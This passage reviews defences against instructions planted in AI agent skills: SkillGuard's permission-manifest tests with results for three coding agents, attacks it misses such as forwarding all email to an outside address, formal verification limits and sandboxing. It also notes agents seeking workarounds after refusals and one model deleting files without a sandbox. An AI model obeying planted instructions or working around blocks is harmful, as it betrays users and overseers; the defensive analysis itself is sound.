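Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard with three agents on 50 skills that contained planted instructions. Each skill had two versions, one with an instruction that blended in and one with an obvious instruction. The table shows results without and then with SkillGuard. The figures for completed work come from the runs with blended instructions.

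| Agent and model | Blended attacks that worked | Obvious attacks that worked | Legitimate tasks completed | Change in average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78 to 54 percent | 56 to 36 percent | 93 percent in both | 42 percent longer |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24 to 6 percent | 48 to 14 percent | 98 to 78 percent | 92 percent longer |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 to 2 percent | 6 to 4 percent | 71 percent in both | 43 percent shorter |
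| All three | 35 to 21 percent | 37 to 18 percent | 87 to 81 percent | Not given |

SkillGuard roughly halved the success rate of the obvious attacks and reduced that of the blended ones somewhat less. More than half of the blended attacks still worked on Gemini CLI. The drop for Claude Code, from 4 to 2 percent, is a difference of one attack, which is too small to show much. Attack success fell most on Codex, but Codex was also the only agent that completed less legitimate work.

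Agents used about 25 percent more tokens on average with SkillGuard. Codex and Gemini CLI took longer because they kept looking for workarounds after a refusal, while Claude Code tended to stop. Blocking an attack can also save time. In one run, an unprotected agent followed a planted instruction and spent almost 20 minutes inventing a history for a project that had none. With SkillGuard on, the agent reported after 80 seconds that it couldn't do the task.

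The tests may understate the protection because the researchers automatically approved every permission that a manifest declared, while a real user might have refused some. But the manifests were probably much better than most authors would write. Two researchers each studied the clean version of every skill, wrote a manifest independently and then settled their differences. In the sample that Pandey and colleagues studied, only 22 percent of existing declarations matched the skill. A manifest that declares too many permissions would let more attacks through, and one that declares too few would block more work.

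The number of different skills may also be smaller than 50. Pan and colleagues report that the manifests contained 171 permissions, an average of 7.4 per skill, which implies about 23 skills.

### Rules that are too coarse

SkillGuard can't stop an attack that uses only permissions the skill already has. In one test, the planted instruction was to forward every incoming email to an outside address. The skill needed permission to send email for its normal work, so SkillGuard allowed the forwarding. In another test, the instruction was to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which takes the same permissions as any other edit.

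Pan and colleagues respond that permissions could be narrower, for example by naming the web domains a skill may contact. This would stop a script that sends a document to a stranger's server, but it might not stop the forwarded email, which could go through the user's usual mail provider. The rule would also have to limit recipients. No file permission would catch the changed words, because the harm is in what the agent writes.

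The researchers also checked whether their list of permissions covers what real skills do. They read 1,260 skills and found 1,408 mentions of things a skill accesses, such as files, websites or passwords, and all but one fitted a category on the list. This is good evidence that the categories are broad enough, but it doesn't show that they are precise enough to separate normal use from misuse.

### Too many prompts

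A permission system can also prompt the user too often. Pan and colleagues rated 53 percent of the permissions in their classification "dangerous", the level at which SkillGuard is designed to ask the user. To reduce the prompts, their design lets the user approve an action for the whole session. The approval keeps the original conditions, so permission to write in one folder doesn't extend to other folders.

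This reduces repeated prompts but doesn't make people read the first one. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about one in seven plainly dangerous commands. If SkillGuard's users were as inattentive, its prompts would stop few attacks. Pan and colleagues' experiment had no users, so it didn't test this, and they don't report how many prompts a person would have seen.

SkillGuard could ask the user less often by blocking whatever a manifest doesn't list. The paper is inconsistent about whether it does this. In one passage, the user decides on undeclared permissions, while in another SkillGuard blocks them, as it did in the tests. Blocking is safer when the user is inattentive, but it makes accurate manifests more important.

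### What a formal proof can establish

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes to prove mathematically that a skill stays within its declaration. The method treats the skill's scripts and the model differently. A script is fixed text that a program can analyse, whereas nobody can predict everything a model might request. Metere therefore assumes that the model may request anything, and combines three checks:

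- An analyser reads each script without running it and works out every kind of access the script could use. If it can't tell, it assumes that the script could do anything.
- The agent program accepts a tool request only if the manifest declares that kind of access.
- A search goes through possible sequences of requests, looking for one that changes something without a matching approval in the agent's log.

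Metere argues that a skill can't use undeclared access if all three checks succeed and the agent program also compares its log with what actually happened. The skill's author would supply the evidence with the skill, and the user's agent would repeat the checks without having to trust the author.

The proof shows less than Metere's definition of the goal requires. Under that definition, a skill fails if the model requests undeclared access, even if the program refuses. The second check shows only that such a request never succeeds, though that is still the result a user needs.

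The guarantee also doesn't cover several kinds of harm. The agent could reveal private information in an ordinary message, which uses no declared access. An attacker could persuade the user to approve a harmful request. A skill can misuse access it truthfully declared, so a proof wouldn't have stopped the forwarded email either. Skills that run code they generate can't pass the first check, even though some of them are useful.

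The search also becomes impractical as the number of requests grows. If a skill declares *d* kinds of access, each request can be one of those or something undeclared, so there are (*d* + 1)ᴷ possible sequences of *K* requests. For ten kinds of access and eight requests, that is 11⁸, or about 214 million, which a computer can check. Metere says that the search would typically need to cover about 100 requests, and 11¹⁰⁰ has more than 100 digits. The theory calls for a solver that doesn't need to try every sequence, but the published program tries them all.

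The first check in the published program is also weaker than the proof requires. The proof needs an analyser that never misses anything a script could do, but the program searches scripts for known patterns, and an attacker could write the same action in a way the patterns don't cover. The program passes its 53 tests, which show that the code works as intended on chosen examples but don't show that the analysis is complete. Metere reports no trials against attackers, so SkillGuard has better evidence of protection in practice.

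SkillGuard and Metere's program use different names for permissions, so a manifest for one wouldn't work with the other. Pandey and colleagues list four open proposals to add permission fields to the skills standard. Few skill authors are likely to write more than one manifest per skill, so a shared vocabulary would probably have to come from the standard. SkillGuard shows that such a vocabulary can work across agents, because only the translation of tool names differs from agent to agent.

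### Limits on running programs

An operating-system sandbox blocks access to a forbidden file or network address when a running program tries to use it, so it doesn't have to predict what a script will do. The block works even if the program downloaded its instructions a moment earlier. This covers the cases that SkillGuard's second agent and Metere's analyser are most likely to miss.

The security company Penligent describes the sandbox as one of several controls in Anthropic's documentation, along with approval prompts, trust checks and a default block on certain download commands. The sandbox's network limit is harder to get around than the block on commands because it applies to every program running in the sandbox.

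Claude Code and Codex can also run commands without a sandbox, so the protection depends on the settings, as became clear when GPT-5.6 deleted files.

A sandbox also partly solves the problem of too many prompts. If a command can reach only the project folder and a few approved addresses, the user has less reason to approve it in advance, and the agent can ask only about actions that need more access. But it is hard to choose limits that don't break ordinary work. An accurate manifest would help, because the agent program could use it to set the sandbox's limits for each skill.
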